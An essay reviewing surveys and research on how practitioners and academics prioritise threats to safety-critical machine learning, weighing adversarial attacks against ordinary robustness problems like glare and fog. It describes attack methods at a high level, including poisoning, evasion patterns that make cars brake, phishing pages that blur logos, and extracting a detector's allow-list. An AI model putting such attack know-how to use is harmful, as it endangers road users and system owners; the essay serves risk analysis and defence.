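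This could produce a gap even between two groups with the same level of concern. Suppose the four ratings count as 1 to 4, a missing rating counts as −1, and the people who give a rating average 3 in both groups. If 9 percent of course-takers and 32 percent of the others gave no rating, the averages would be 2.64 and 1.72, almost identical to the published figures for evasion. The published gap may therefore reflect how many people understood the question, how concerned they were, or both.

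The researchers acknowledge that cause and effect could also run the other way. Someone who already worries about attacks has more reason to take a course on them.

An earlier survey found no link between practitioners' knowledge and how important they consider security. *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) analysed answers that 83 practitioners, most of them working in Europe, gave between July and October 2020. The questionnaire described four attacks (model inversion, impersonation, poisoning and evasion), and 24 percent had heard of none of them. Yet 65 percent called securing machine learning models important or very important.

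The researchers calculated an awareness score from respondents' familiarity with attacks and defences. Its correlation with the importance they gave to security was 0.07 (95 percent confidence interval roughly −0.15 to 0.29), so a strong link is very unlikely but a weak one is possible. If there is no link, about 13 of the 20 people who had heard of none of the attacks would have called security important. Someone who knows nothing about attacks on models can therefore give security a high or a low rating.

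The two surveys measured different kinds of concern, so their results don't flatly contradict each other. Boenisch and colleagues asked how important security is in general. Few people would deny that it matters, especially in a questionnaire introduced as a study of security and privacy awareness. Grosse and colleagues asked whether specific attacks were relevant to respondents' own work, which may require more knowledge of the attacks to answer.

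Knowledge is also hard to measure. In the drawing study, a participant who reported knowing a lot about the subject seemed to think that poisoning affected only neural networks. Another reported no knowledge of security but correctly explained how someone could copy the company's model.

Kakkad and colleagues claim that a background in cybersecurity makes professionals more concerned about attacks, but their data do not support this. Their measure of concern was how relevant respondents considered security to machine learning:

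| | Extremely relevant | Moderately relevant | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cybersecurity education (7 people)** | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| **No cybersecurity education (5 people)** | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The people without a cybersecurity education were more likely to choose the highest rating. The reported p-value is also wrong. Fisher's exact test, which suits small tables like this, adds the probability of the observed table to the probabilities of all other possible tables that are no more likely. The paper gives only the probability of the observed table, 0.035. The full sum is 0.072, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

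For education in privacy, the paper reports an even stronger result of 0.001. But its own formula gives 0.18, and the full test gives 0.73, so there is no sign of a link.

The second part of the study comes closer to testing whether learning about attacks changes people's views. Fifteen students attempted two security puzzles, one of which involved poisoning a bakery's chatbot. Afterwards, more of them than before disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security were unrelated. But the students were mostly security enthusiasts, there was no comparison group, and people can recognise the connection without worrying about attacks.

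Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the low ratings for attacks, but the evidence is too weak to predict how much the 2017 ratings would change if respondents first learned about each attack. A new survey could describe the attacks in plain language, as Grosse and colleagues did, and report "I don't know" answers separately from the ratings.

### Respondents whose products can injure people

None of these studies reports how many respondents worked on safety-critical products, and their industry categories are only a rough guide:

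- **Siva Kumar and colleagues:** five health care organisations, and none with a product like a car or drone.
- **Bieringer and colleagues:** three people from the same health care company.
- **Grosse and colleagues:** 18 people in health care. Transport was among the industries respondents could choose, but the paper gives no number for it.
- **Boenisch and colleagues:** many respondents worked with smart environments and connected devices, which may or may not be able to injure anyone.
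- **Kakkad and colleagues:** the paper does not break down the 12 professionals by industry.

The largest group, health care, had 18 respondents, but few of them may build safety-critical products, because health care also includes billing and medical records. Grosse and colleagues compared health care workers with the other respondents on only one attack, membership inference, and found no clear difference. That attack threatens patients' privacy rather than their physical safety.

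The studies also do not report separate answers from security staff at car makers or medical-device manufacturers. These staff would be better placed than most respondents to judge whether an attacker could reach a product and what harm might follow. Some of the attacks in the surveys could also affect their companies. For example, a car maker that pays a contractor to label images of animals could face the same sabotage as the company whose labellers feared losing their jobs.

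## What researchers study compared with what industry asks for

Specialists in checking safety-critical machine learning seem to have given attacks little attention, like the practitioners who answered the 2017 survey. When the SMILE project reviewed 64 of the specialists' papers, attacks came up less often than any other challenge. The large literature on attacks comes from general machine learning research, which had produced about 16,500 papers on adversarial examples and related subjects by September 2026. The difference in attention to attacks is therefore mainly between practitioners and general machine learning researchers.

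### How to measure what researchers study

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Counting papers on a topic | How large a literature is | Whether researchers prefer the topic to others, unless someone counts those too. A four-page workshop paper also counts as much as ten years' work |
| Sorting a sample of papers by topic | Which problems researchers raise and which they try to solve | Papers that the selection rules leave out. Results also depend on where the person sorting them draws the boundaries |
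| Surveying academics | What they consider important | What they actually work on |
| Reading an expert committee's research agenda | What experts think researchers should study | What researchers study now |

None of these measures covers confidential work inside companies, so they would not count the work of a car maker that had a hundred people working on fog and rain but published no papers.

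### The 64 papers in the SMILE review

Borg and colleagues built their sample by snowballing. They chose 14 varied papers through Google Scholar, looked at the papers these cited and the later papers that cited them, and repeated the process with what they found. Two researchers proposed papers and two others checked them. They included papers on engineering machine learning systems for autonomous machines that also covered verification and validation or safety analysis.

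Snowballing works well in a young field without a settled vocabulary, but it can miss groups of researchers who don't cite one another. Safety engineers and people who study attacks could easily be two such groups.

The team then sorted the challenges described in the papers into the seven types it later used in the questionnaire.

| Challenge | Distinct challenges found | Papers describing them |
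|---|---|---|
| State-space explosion | 6 | 4 |
| Robustness | 4 | 4 |
| Requirements specification | 3 | 2 |
| Test specification | 3 | 3 |
| Systems engineering | 2 | 2 |
| Transparency | 2 | 2 |
| Adversarial attacks | 1 | 1 |

All 21 challenges come from eight of the 64 papers, which is too few for a ranking. Even if researchers raised all seven types equally often, at least one type would have at most one entry about four times in five by chance. The counts therefore can't show, for example, that these researchers considered attacks less important than transparency. But if attacks had been a major concern in this literature, they would probably have come up in more than one paper.

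Twenty-nine of the papers in the review appeared between 2002 and 2007, mostly about neural networks in adaptive flight controllers, which adjust how an aircraft responds while it is flying. These papers could not have discussed the finding that faint patterns can fool deep neural networks, because researchers first showed this in 2013. Another 25 papers appeared between 2013 and 2016, when cars had become the main application. The review is therefore a poor guide to how much safety researchers have written about attacks since.

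### Proofs and simulations

Borg and colleagues also sorted researchers' proposed solutions into five types, and the 2017 respondents rated how promising each type was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Type of solution | Papers proposing it | Median rating | Most common rating | People who rated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic methods, such as calculating a model's uncertainty | 9 | 3 | 3 | 39 |
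| Formal methods, which prove mathematically that a specification holds | 8 | 4 | 4 | 41 |
| Control theory, which uses methods from automatic control to check learning behaviour | 8 | 4 | 4 | 36 |
| Test case design | 5 | 4 | 5 | 41 |
| Process guidelines, for example on collecting training data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 41 |

Twenty-five of the 34 papers in the table proposed probabilistic methods, formal methods or control theory. Practitioners preferred simulated test cases, which 18 of them called extremely promising and 12 moderately promising. They gave the lowest ratings to probabilistic methods, the most common type in the literature.

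The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Four of the five types have the same median, so practitioners did not dismiss formal methods or control theory. The labels also changed between the review and the questionnaire. The review's category was "test case design", which covered any way of creating effective tests, but respondents rated "simulated test cases". Some respondents may have liked the simulation more than the test design.

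Part of the difference also comes from the older aviation papers. Probabilistic methods were especially popular in the first wave of research, and papers on test case design for machine learning appeared only after 2012. Control theory suits a flight controller that keeps learning in the air, because engineers need to know that the aircraft will remain stable. It is less obviously useful for an animal detector whose weights stay fixed between software updates. A sample limited to recent papers on cars might have come closer to what the respondents wanted.

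Borg and colleagues cite a study that gives some independent support for the practitioners' interest in simulation. In its interviews and focus groups with 26 automotive experts in five countries, virtual testing and simulation were among the main challenges. The Swedish workshop participants favoured safety cages, but the 2017 questionnaire did not list these as a separate solution, so respondents could not directly rank a safety cage above a simulation or a proof.

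### No solutions for requirements or integration

None of the proposed solutions addressed requirements specification or systems engineering. Borg and colleagues call this a research gap, but their selection rules may have created part of it. They excluded papers about requirements engineering or software architecture that did not also deal with verification, validation or safety analysis. They could therefore have missed a paper that only presented a good way to write requirements for an animal detector.

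The literature has so many formal methods that its lack of solutions for requirements is still striking. A proof needs a precise statement to prove, and nobody can write one for how an animal appears in a camera image.

*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) identified the same problem after a series of US workshops for academia, industry and government. It called the lack of clear, usable requirements for new kinds of autonomous system a significant bottleneck for verification. The workshops were not limited to papers on verification, so the SMILE selection rules can't explain this finding.

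Researchers also don't necessarily work on the problems they raise most often. Only two of the 21 challenges in the review concerned transparency, yet more of the proposed solutions addressed transparency than any other challenge. Robustness ranked second among the challenges raised but was not in the top two for solutions. Whether academics "focus on" a problem can therefore depend on whether one counts the challenges they raise or the solutions they propose.

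### The size of the literature on attacks

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, kept a running list of papers on adversarial examples posted to the preprint site arXiv. In his August 2019 conference talk *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning*, he put the literature at more than 1,000 papers, growing by more than one a day. The list had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*.

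A research group at Waseda University in Japan has continued the list automatically. It added 2,806 papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, or about eight a day, including 226 in August 2026. This brings the combined total to 16,503.

The newer figures depend on a classifier that the group trained on Carlini's list. It scores each paper, and those scoring 40 percent or more go on the list. Given two papers held back from training, one that belonged on the list and one that didn't, it would score the one that belonged higher 99.8 percent of the time.

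Even so, a classifier this good can add many irrelevant papers, because most of the papers it screens are irrelevant. If it screened 100,000 papers, of which 2,000 belonged on the list, and wrongly accepted 1 percent of the rest, it would add 980 irrelevant papers. One title from August 2026 describes using machine learning to detect SQL injection, a conventional attack on databases, which suggests that the paper is about defending websites rather than fooling a model.

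The list also covers much more than attacks on cameras. The August titles include attempts to make chatbots ignore their safety rules, poisoned documents for language models to retrieve, and ways to get malware past a detector. Some papers concern vehicles, including one on recognising traffic signs and another on attacking the calibration of autonomous vehicles. Only a fraction of the 16,503 papers would be directly useful to someone building an animal-detection camera.

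The total is good evidence that the attack literature is large, but showing that researchers prefer to study attacks over ordinary robustness would require a similar count of papers on rain, glare, dirty lenses and distribution shift. According to the National Academies, machine learning researchers have instead concentrated on how well a model performs under expected conditions and have only recently begun to pay more attention to robustness.

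### Building with machine learning or checking its safety

Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, tested a suspicion that researchers were more interested in putting machine learning into safety-critical systems than in finding out whether the results were safe. They searched 16 conferences and journals for papers published between 2015 and 2020 and found 140 relevant ones. Some fitted more than one category:

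- 38 applied machine learning in a safety-critical system, as someone would by designing a network to detect animals.
- 36 assessed the safety of systems with learned components, for example by examining whether that network was reliable enough for a car.
- 74 used machine learning as a tool for analysing safety, for example to find patterns in accident records.

Overall, the suspicion turned out to be wrong, because the first two categories were almost equal. The balance differed somewhat between research communities:

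| Where the papers appeared | Applying machine learning | Assessing its safety | Using it to analyse safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety conferences and journals | 14 | 15 | 51 |
| Software engineering | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| Machine learning | 23 | 19 | 11 |

These columns add up to 41, 41 and 76, slightly more than the totals the paper gives elsewhere. The difference is too small to change the overall pattern.

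The search covered only titles that combined a machine learning term with "safety", "certification", "assurance" or "risk". It would have excluded a paper called "Detecting Moose with Neural Networks", even if a car maker later used the network. It would also have missed most papers on adversarial examples, because their titles are more likely to contain "attack" or "robustness".

Askarpour and colleagues suspected that this approach missed many applications of machine learning, so they searched two transport conferences for machine learning terms alone, assuming that safety matters in any paper about intelligent vehicles. They did find a large gap there. They found no papers that assessed the safety of learned components in six years of the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, and only a couple in the other conference.

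The broader search was bound to find more applications because it no longer required a safety term in the title. The near absence of safety assessments is more informative. An engineer who attended only the vehicle conferences would have seen almost none of this work, though researchers may have preferred to publish it elsewhere. In the same study, Askarpour and colleagues found at least three papers on assuring machine learning for automated driving at SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety.

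The number of safety assessments rose in 2020, and Askarpour and colleagues concluded that their original suspicion would have been correct before that year. Their data end in 2020, so they can't show whether the increase continued.

### What academics and employers want graduates to know

*Transforming Aerospace Autonomy Education and Research* (Cummings, Morgansen and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey on aerospace education that compared academics and employers more directly. The survey received 132 responses, split roughly equally among academia, industry and government. Topcu and colleagues summarised the results.

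In a survey about educating people to work on autonomous aircraft and spacecraft, academics ranked machine learning as the most important topic, while respondents from industry and government considered safety, certification, cybersecurity and systems integration more urgent. Between 80 and 90 percent of the industry and government respondents saw an urgent need for graduates with a background in autonomy, but only 30 percent of those respondents were confident that new recruits were prepared for the work.

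These priorities match those in the other surveys, where practitioners worried about requirements, testing and fitting a learned component into a larger system. Cybersecurity does not fit the idea that practitioners care little about attackers, but the term covers much more than adversarial examples, as it did in the Perforce poll.

The survey was about education, and people can have different priorities for teaching and research. An academic might put machine learning first because students need to understand it before they can assess its safety. Employers may have named certification because recruits didn't know about it, even if they considered machine learning just as important. Topcu and colleagues give no percentages for the individual topics, so it is unclear how far apart the groups were. With about 44 people in each group, a modest difference could be due to chance.

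### The National Academies' research agenda

The 2025 report by the National Academies sets out ten gaps in research on machine learning for safety-critical systems, based on the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. They can be matched loosely to the challenges from the 2017 survey:

| Research needed | Closest challenge in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Tools for specifying what training data must contain, and for collecting it | Requirements specification |
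| Benchmark datasets for safety-critical tasks | Test specification |
| Learning methods that cope with changing conditions | Robustness |
| Ways to stop models from relying on misleading patterns, or at least to detect it | Robustness |
| Explanations of outputs that don't require so much manual work | Transparency |
| Ways to represent uncertainty in complex predictions, and to calibrate it (two gaps) | None |
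| Verification methods that work for larger networks | State-space explosion |
| Evaluation of whole systems throughout their working lives | Systems engineering |
| Measures and guardrails for particular tasks and situations | Test specification |

The list includes both areas for which the SMILE review found no solutions. It also supports the practitioners' interest in whole systems. The National Academies write in the report's summary that machine learning researchers have focused almost entirely on how components perform in isolation.

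The National Academies have proposed benchmark datasets that could bring research closer to what safety engineers need. Most benchmarks produce a single average. Suppose an animal detector misses 1 percent of animals by day and 10 percent at night. If 5 percent of the test images show night scenes, the average miss rate is 1.45 percent, but a driver who encounters animals equally often by day and at night would experience a rate of 5.5 percent. The proposed datasets would be divided into scenarios, each with an estimate of how severe the harm could be. Developers would have to keep the risk below a set limit for every mix of scenarios in a given range, including mixes with many night drives.

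The two gaps on uncertainty have no clear counterpart in the 2017 questionnaire, although one automotive respondent complained about uncertain sensor data. A single probability can represent a detector's uncertainty about whether an animal is present. Uncertainty about where a deer will go is harder to represent, because it might run across the road or back into the forest. A single bell curve fitted to both possibilities would be centred on the deer staying where it is. The National Academies note that researchers often use such a distribution because it is practical, but that it often fits poorly.

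None of the ten gaps concerns attacks. The National Academies list vulnerability to malicious attacks among the risks of machine learning and want evaluations to cover security as well as accuracy, but they consider real-world shifts, such as a change in the weather, more relevant in most applications. This matches the practitioners' ranking, though it is a committee's judgment rather than a count of accidents.

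Research on attacks and research on safety overlap in verification. A typical verification method tries to prove that no small change to an image can alter a network's output. The proof is short for a simplified animal detector whose score is a weighted sum of *n* pixels, with weights of *m* or −*m*. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the score can fall by at most ε*mn*. A detector with score *s* and threshold *t* will still report the animal if *s* − ε*mn* is greater than *t*.

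Real networks are much harder to verify. Many of their units switch between two modes depending on the input, and if a verification program cannot determine which mode applies, it may have to examine both. Twenty such splits can produce about a million cases. Researchers mostly compare their methods on small images, such as handwritten digits. The National Academies describe these methods as orders of magnitude behind the networks now used for perception.

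A faster program would not solve the problem of fog, which changes many pixels by large amounts in a coordinated way. An ε large enough to allow for dense fog would also allow images in which the moose had been painted out, and no detector could pass. The National Academies suggest using generative models, which learn to produce realistic images, to describe changes such as bad weather, and then verifying the detector against those changes. The proof would hold only for the kinds of weather that the generative model had learned to reproduce.

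## Why practitioners and researchers set different priorities

Researchers who study attacks mostly ask what an attacker could do to a model, while people who build products have to consider what someone is likely to do and which other problems they could fix with the same time and money. This difference probably explains much of the gap in priorities. Evidence from computer security supports this explanation, since criminals trying to get past a learned detector tend to blur or crop a logo instead of calculating the best change to each pixel. But none of the studies below asked safety engineers why they rated attacks lower, so the evidence for all the explanations is indirect.

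### Attackers with too much access

Many published attacks work only if the attacker can read the model's weights, change a large share of its training data or send it hundreds of test inputs. An engineer whose company allows none of this could reasonably give these attacks low priority.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) checked how often companies allow such access. Between April and July 2023 they surveyed 271 people who worked with AI, about 9 percent of them at car makers or suppliers. They compared the answers with the assumptions in research on six attacks: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model theft, membership inference and attribute inference (working out a sensitive property of the training data).

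| What the attacker needs | What research papers assume | What respondents reported |
|---|---|---|
| Control of training data | 13 of 16 poisoning papers altered 10 to 30 percent of the data | 7 percent let outsiders reach their training data, and fewer than 11 percent took 10 to 30 percent of it from public sources |
| The weights, and a way to submit inputs | Usual for "white-box" evasion | 4 percent gave outsiders both |
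| A way to submit inputs, without the weights | Usual for "black-box" evasion | 35 percent |
| Enough test inputs | 8 of 11 black-box papers needed 100 to 1,000 | 37 percent allowed none, 16 percent fewer than 100, 5 percent 100 to 1,000, and 16 percent any number |

The mismatch in the last row is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 500 test inputs also works against a company that allows an unlimited number. About 24 percent of respondents allowed at least 1,000, and another 19 percent did not answer the question.

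Grosse and colleagues also found that all six attacks were possible against some of the systems. Keeping outsiders away from the training data does not fully prevent poisoning. Forty-eight percent of respondents adapted models that somebody else had trained, and an attacker could tamper with the original model without touching the company's own data. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, 10 percent had taken more than three quarters of it from public sources, where an attacker might already have altered it.

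The argument about access is weakest for products like the animal-detection camera. Anyone who buys the car can hold printed patterns in front of the camera and watch whether the car brakes, so an attacker can run unlimited tests that the manufacturer never meant to allow. The model's weights are harder to get, but every car contains a copy. The survey recorded only the kinds of access respondents knew about, and the paper warns that real exposure may be higher.

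Researchers also have a good reason to assume a powerful attacker. A defence that withstands someone who knows everything about the model should withstand someone who knows less, and companies cannot count on keeping the model's details secret forever. A practitioner can accept this reasoning and still see no urgent need to act on it.

### Easier ways to cause a crash

An attacker who wants to harm people or make money will usually choose the easiest method that works. If that method needs no knowledge of machine learning, practitioners have little reason to worry about the sophisticated attacks in research papers.

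Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this argument using the example of a stop sign in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. An attacker could alter the sign so that self-driving cars misread it but people don't notice the change. This takes effort and expertise, and the altered sign may not fool a different model or work from a different angle. Knocking the sign over or covering it with a bag is easier, requires no expertise, and hides the sign from every car. Car makers have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them down.

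The paper found no convincing example of a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes to the input invisible. People who illegally stream a boxing match, for instance, crop the picture or add a wide border to get past copyright detectors, and their viewers do not mind.

Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less visible attack has some advantages. It can last longer before anyone notices, and the attacker can deny it more easily. People will soon report a stop sign lying on the ground, but they might leave an odd-looking sticker in place for months.

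In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords, for evidence of what attackers actually do. The gradient in the title is a calculation that shows how changing each pixel would change a model's output. In July 2022, a commercial detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages before finding 100 that might be adversarial examples.

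The methods on those 100 pages were simple. Twenty-five changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo, 20 cropped the image and 16 left out the name. Some pages combined several methods. The authors saw little resemblance to attacks that use gradients, although they concede that only the attackers could confirm how they made the pages.

The sample may also have missed the most skilful attacks. Analysts did not see pages that the detector confidently classified as harmless, and a skilful attacker would aim for that result. The study is therefore good evidence that simple methods are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

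Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed a 2021 contest in which participants had to get ten phishing pages past seven machine-learning detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page. The two winners sent only 320 test inputs but took 42 days, while a single person in third place sent 608 and finished in 12. Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by the number of test inputs, and by that measure the winners' attack took the least. But a criminal paying for skilled labour would probably not find it the cheapest, because it took so much longer.

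The contest also shows that determined people can beat learned detectors, with or without gradients. Attackers' ability to use simple methods therefore better explains low concern about adversarial examples than low concern about attackers in general. Blurring a logo is still a deliberate attempt to make a learned component fail, which is how the 2017 survey defined an adversarial attack. A stop sign on the ground does not fit that definition, because a detector that reports no sign is working correctly.

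### What a defence costs

Practitioners may also give attacks a low priority because the available defences need much more computing and can make a model less accurate. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the computing needed to train a robust model (one that resists attackers) at 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount. Such models also tend to make more errors on normal inputs, because they ignore weak patterns that are useful for prediction but easy for attackers to exploit.

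The paper uses a simple model to compare the benefit with the loss of accuracy. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy *A*, a share *p* of all inputs are attacks, and every attack succeeds. Its overall error rate is:

(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p* = 1 − *A* + *pA*

A robust model loses *z* in accuracy but is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs, so its error rate is 1 − *A* + *z*. If all errors are equally serious, the robust model is better only when *z* is smaller than *pA*. When *A* is 95 percent and attacks make up 1 percent of inputs, *pA* is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be more than 94.05 percent accurate to be better.

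Attacks on a car's camera would probably be much rarer. If one image in 10,000 were attacked, the acceptable loss of accuracy would fall to less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of real models in which one defended model was worthwhile only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time, which for a camera would be more than four minutes of every hour.

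Errors do not always cost the same, though. A bank may recover a loan that it approved by mistake, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. If an error caused by an attack costs *r* times as much as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss of accuracy becomes:

*rpA* ÷ (1 − *p* + *rp*)

The calculation here corrects a misprint in the general equation that appears in both versions of the paper. With one attack in 10,000 inputs and *r* = 100, the acceptable loss is 0.94 percentage points, almost the same as for attacks that are 100 times as common but do no more harm than ordinary errors. An attack that makes a car brake in front of a lorry on a busy motorway could do far more harm than the average false alarm.

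A manufacturer of safety-critical products has more reason to worry about lost accuracy than about the extra cost of training. If that cost is *D* per prediction and all errors cost the same, the training is justified only when an error costs more than *D* ÷ (*pA* − *z*). With attacks at 1 percent and half a percentage point of lost accuracy, that threshold is about 222 times *D*. A fleet's cameras process billions of images, so *D* would be tiny compared with the cost of a crash.

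Raff and colleagues argue that changes to the rest of the system can often reduce the risk more cheaply. A company can attach a digital signature to every training image and its label so that later tampering can be detected. It can also have several people label the same image, check a random sample of predictions by hand, and retrain regularly so that old attacks stop working. For the animal-detection camera, the designers could let the car brake hard only if radar also detects something in the lane. That would also stop false alarms caused by shadows, and a team might pay for it for that reason alone.

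Both versions of the paper rate poisoning as unrealistic or impractical and evasion by an attacker with limited knowledge of the model as realistic. The organisations in the Microsoft interviews feared almost the opposite. The paper's ratings are its authors' own judgment, and the 2025 conference version adds that they apply to an average company and do not rule out an attack on a particular one.

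Cars may well be an exception, because customers receive the software with the car. In the paper's case studies, robust models seemed most useful after thieves had stolen data, or when customers received a product they could take apart. For example, the antivirus program Cylance contained a list of features that marked a file as harmless. Researchers extracted the list and added those features to malicious files.

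Cost better explains why companies don't deploy defences than why practitioners rate the problem as less important. Practitioners put robustness first even though collecting enough images of animals in fog and low sun is also expensive.

### Staff who cannot assess the risk

Practitioners may give attacks on machine learning a low priority because they know little about them, have not been asked to deal with them, or have no way to test for them. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers and found all three obstacles. Nearly half had not known about such attacks, and only one had ever built a defence.

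Most participants learned what their projects, employers or degree courses required, which rarely included attacks. Those who had heard of attacks had often done so by chance, for example through a podcast. Some found the research papers too difficult or too far removed from a working product.

Only one participant had tested a model for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Others tried to break their models with unusual inputs. Such tests can find ordinary failures but are unlikely to find a pattern that an attacker has calculated to fool the model. No participant monitored a deployed model for attacks.

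Some practitioners had also misjudged their exposure to attacks. One worked for a company that let outsiders submit inputs to its models, but believed adversarial examples were possible only if someone broke into the company's servers. Another relied on the security team as the first line of defence. A security team may stop an intruder, but it does little against a customer who misuses normal access.

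Nobody was clearly responsible for protecting the models. Participants suggested the security staff, the web developers or the owner of the company, and one said, "It's not my problem, actually." Several had no time or budget for the work. The exception was a participant at a defence contractor, whose team often encountered attacks and had specialists to deal with them. The participant put the cost at millions of dollars a year. Siva Kumar and colleagues also found that organisations lacked the tools to detect and respond to attacks.

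This explains the lack of action well, but it explains the ratings less convincingly. Practitioners also lacked tools and guidance for requirements and testing, and they still considered those problems important. Boenisch and colleagues found no clear link in their survey between how much people knew about attacks and how important they considered security. Cause and effect could also be reversed, because a company that considers attacks unlikely has little reason to train staff or appoint someone to deal with them.

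Grosse and colleagues found no sign that people who knew more about AI security gave outsiders less access to their data or models. But because they checked 56 relationships at once, they used a strict test that could easily have missed a correlation weaker than about 0.2.

Mink and colleagues recruited almost all their participants through Upwork, a website for freelancers. Most worked on subjects such as sales forecasts, property prices and customer data. One listed project involved detecting faulty car parts, but none involved controlling a vehicle. A car maker with a separate cybersecurity department may divide responsibility more clearly, or it may have the same problem if that department knows little about neural networks.

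### Problems that suit a research paper

The explanations so far concern practitioners. Researchers may prefer attacks because they can state the problem in one line and measure progress with one number. In the usual version, the attacker starts with an image *x* whose correct label is *y* and looks for the change δ that does the most damage:

maximise *L*(*x* + δ, *y*), with the size of δ no greater than ε

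Here *L* measures how wrong the model is, and ε is the largest change allowed. The score is the share of test images that the model still gets right. Anyone with a public set of images and enough computing power can try to beat the best score.

Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences that used essentially these rules, and concluded that measurable rules make follow-up research easier. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had helped introduce this test as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. He hoped the solutions would also work elsewhere, but they mostly did not. The best defence for images of handwritten digits failed every time an attacker changed only the background, even though the digits remained clear.

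Evaluating defences was also difficult. The most damaging change is so hard to find that researchers have to approximate it, and a weak approximation makes a defence look stronger than it is. Later work showed that 18 proposed defences were less effective than their inventors had reported, and other researchers can also publish papers about such failures.

Research on requirements or integration is much harder to organise. To study how engineers turn "do not hit large animals" into an accuracy target, a researcher would need a company's specifications, its test results and probably its contracts with suppliers. The project might take years, and its findings might apply only to that company.

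A review by Apruzzese and colleagues fits this explanation. It covered all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Eighty percent of the papers used benchmarks, 63 percent used images and only 20 percent tested real systems. More than a quarter did not mention costs. The team partly blames companies that keep their systems closed, and suggests that these companies publish outlines of how their systems work or reward researchers who report weaknesses.

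Neither paper reports asking researchers why they chose their topics, though, and a convenient benchmark can't be the whole reason, because researchers could also score a detector on photographs taken in fog. Adversarial examples probably attracted researchers partly because they were surprising. Nobody expected a network that recognises a school bus to fail because of a change that people cannot see. Goodfellow also defends the study of small changes as basic research that can reveal fundamental weaknesses in neural networks, an aim that doesn't require a realistic attacker.

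### What safety assessors ask for

Engineers who must satisfy an assessor will work first on the evidence the assessor requires. Road vehicle standards now treat low sun and gaps in the training data as safety matters, while cybersecurity has its own standard and often its own department. Safety engineers might rate attacks as a low priority because someone else deals with them.

Interviews by Mink and colleagues provide some indirect support. Several participants had learned about security only because an employer or client required a course. These courses covered passwords, phishing and data access, and no participant recalled one that covered attacks on models. But the study did not include safety assessors.

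The 2017 survey gives a good reason to doubt this explanation. Its respondents put robustness first before there was a road vehicle standard on hazards such as low sun, so the standard cannot have caused their preference. Experienced engineers may instead have written the standard because the problem already worried them.

Legal requirements could still change priorities. Meeting cybersecurity regulations was already the most common security challenge in the 2025 Perforce poll. Grosse and colleagues note that Article 15 of the EU's AI Act names both poisoning and evasion, although it requires measures against them only "where appropriate". The effect on cars, aircraft and trains will depend on the approval rules for each.

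### Glare and attacks in one calculation

Safety engineers can compare two hazards by estimating the expected harm from each:

- **Glare:** exposure × failure rate × severity
- **Attack:** attempts × success rate × severity

In an example with invented numbers, 100,000 cars have the animal-detection camera. In one year, these cars encounter an animal in low sun 2,000 times, and the detector misses 5 percent of the animals. Most drivers see the animal themselves, so each miss causes an average of 0.02 serious injuries. In the same year, ten people put up a printed pattern to make passing cars brake. Three in ten patterns work, and each sudden stop causes an average of 0.05 serious injuries.

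| Hazard (invented numbers) | Events per year | Share that succeed or fail dangerously | Serious injuries per dangerous event | Serious injuries per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 2,000 | 5% | 0.02 | 2 |
| Attacks, if each pattern affects one car | 10 | 30% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Attacks, if each pattern faces 200 cars | 2,000 | 30% | 0.05 | 30 |

If each pattern affects one car, glare causes about 13 times as much harm as the patterns do. Raising the patterns' success rate would not reverse the order, because even patterns that always worked would cause only 0.5 injuries a year. For patterns to cause more harm than glare, the severity would have to rise from 0.05 to more than 0.67 injuries per stop, or the number of attempts from 10 to at least 134.

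The number of cars that each pattern reaches matters most in this example. If every pattern stays up long enough for 14 equipped cars to pass, attacks cause more harm than glare. With 200 cars per pattern, they cause 15 times as much harm as glare. The police would probably remove a pattern after the first crash, but only if they realised what had caused it.

The manufacturer could estimate an attack's success rate from experiments, but not the number of attempts. If there could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000 attempts a year, and each attack affects one car, the expected harm ranges from 0.015 injuries a year, well below the figure for glare, to 15, well above it. Engineers who agree on all the measurements can therefore still disagree about whether attacks or glare should take priority.

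### Attackers who adapt

Past attacks are a poor guide to the number of future attempts because attackers, unlike sun glare, can react to what the manufacturer does. An attacker who fails with one pattern can try another and publish the one that works, so a year with no attacks could be followed by hundreds in a week.

The same problem affects defences. Mink and colleagues note that many early defences failed once attackers took them into account when calculating the next attack. A hazard like fog does not change in response to safety measures.

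An attack may also work on a whole fleet, because thousands of cars can run the same network with the same weights. For related reasons, Goodfellow disagreed with part of the paper he wrote with Gilmer and colleagues, arguing that the overall number of errors matters less for security than whether attackers can find an error easily, repeat it reliably and use it against other models. A detector can have a very low error rate on ordinary roads and still have one weakness that meets all three conditions.

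Ordinary failures can also affect a whole fleet. If low sun blinds one car's detector, it will probably blind the others that use the same camera and network. But an attacker can choose the time and place, such as a motorway at rush hour, so the severity of past false alarms is a poor guide too.

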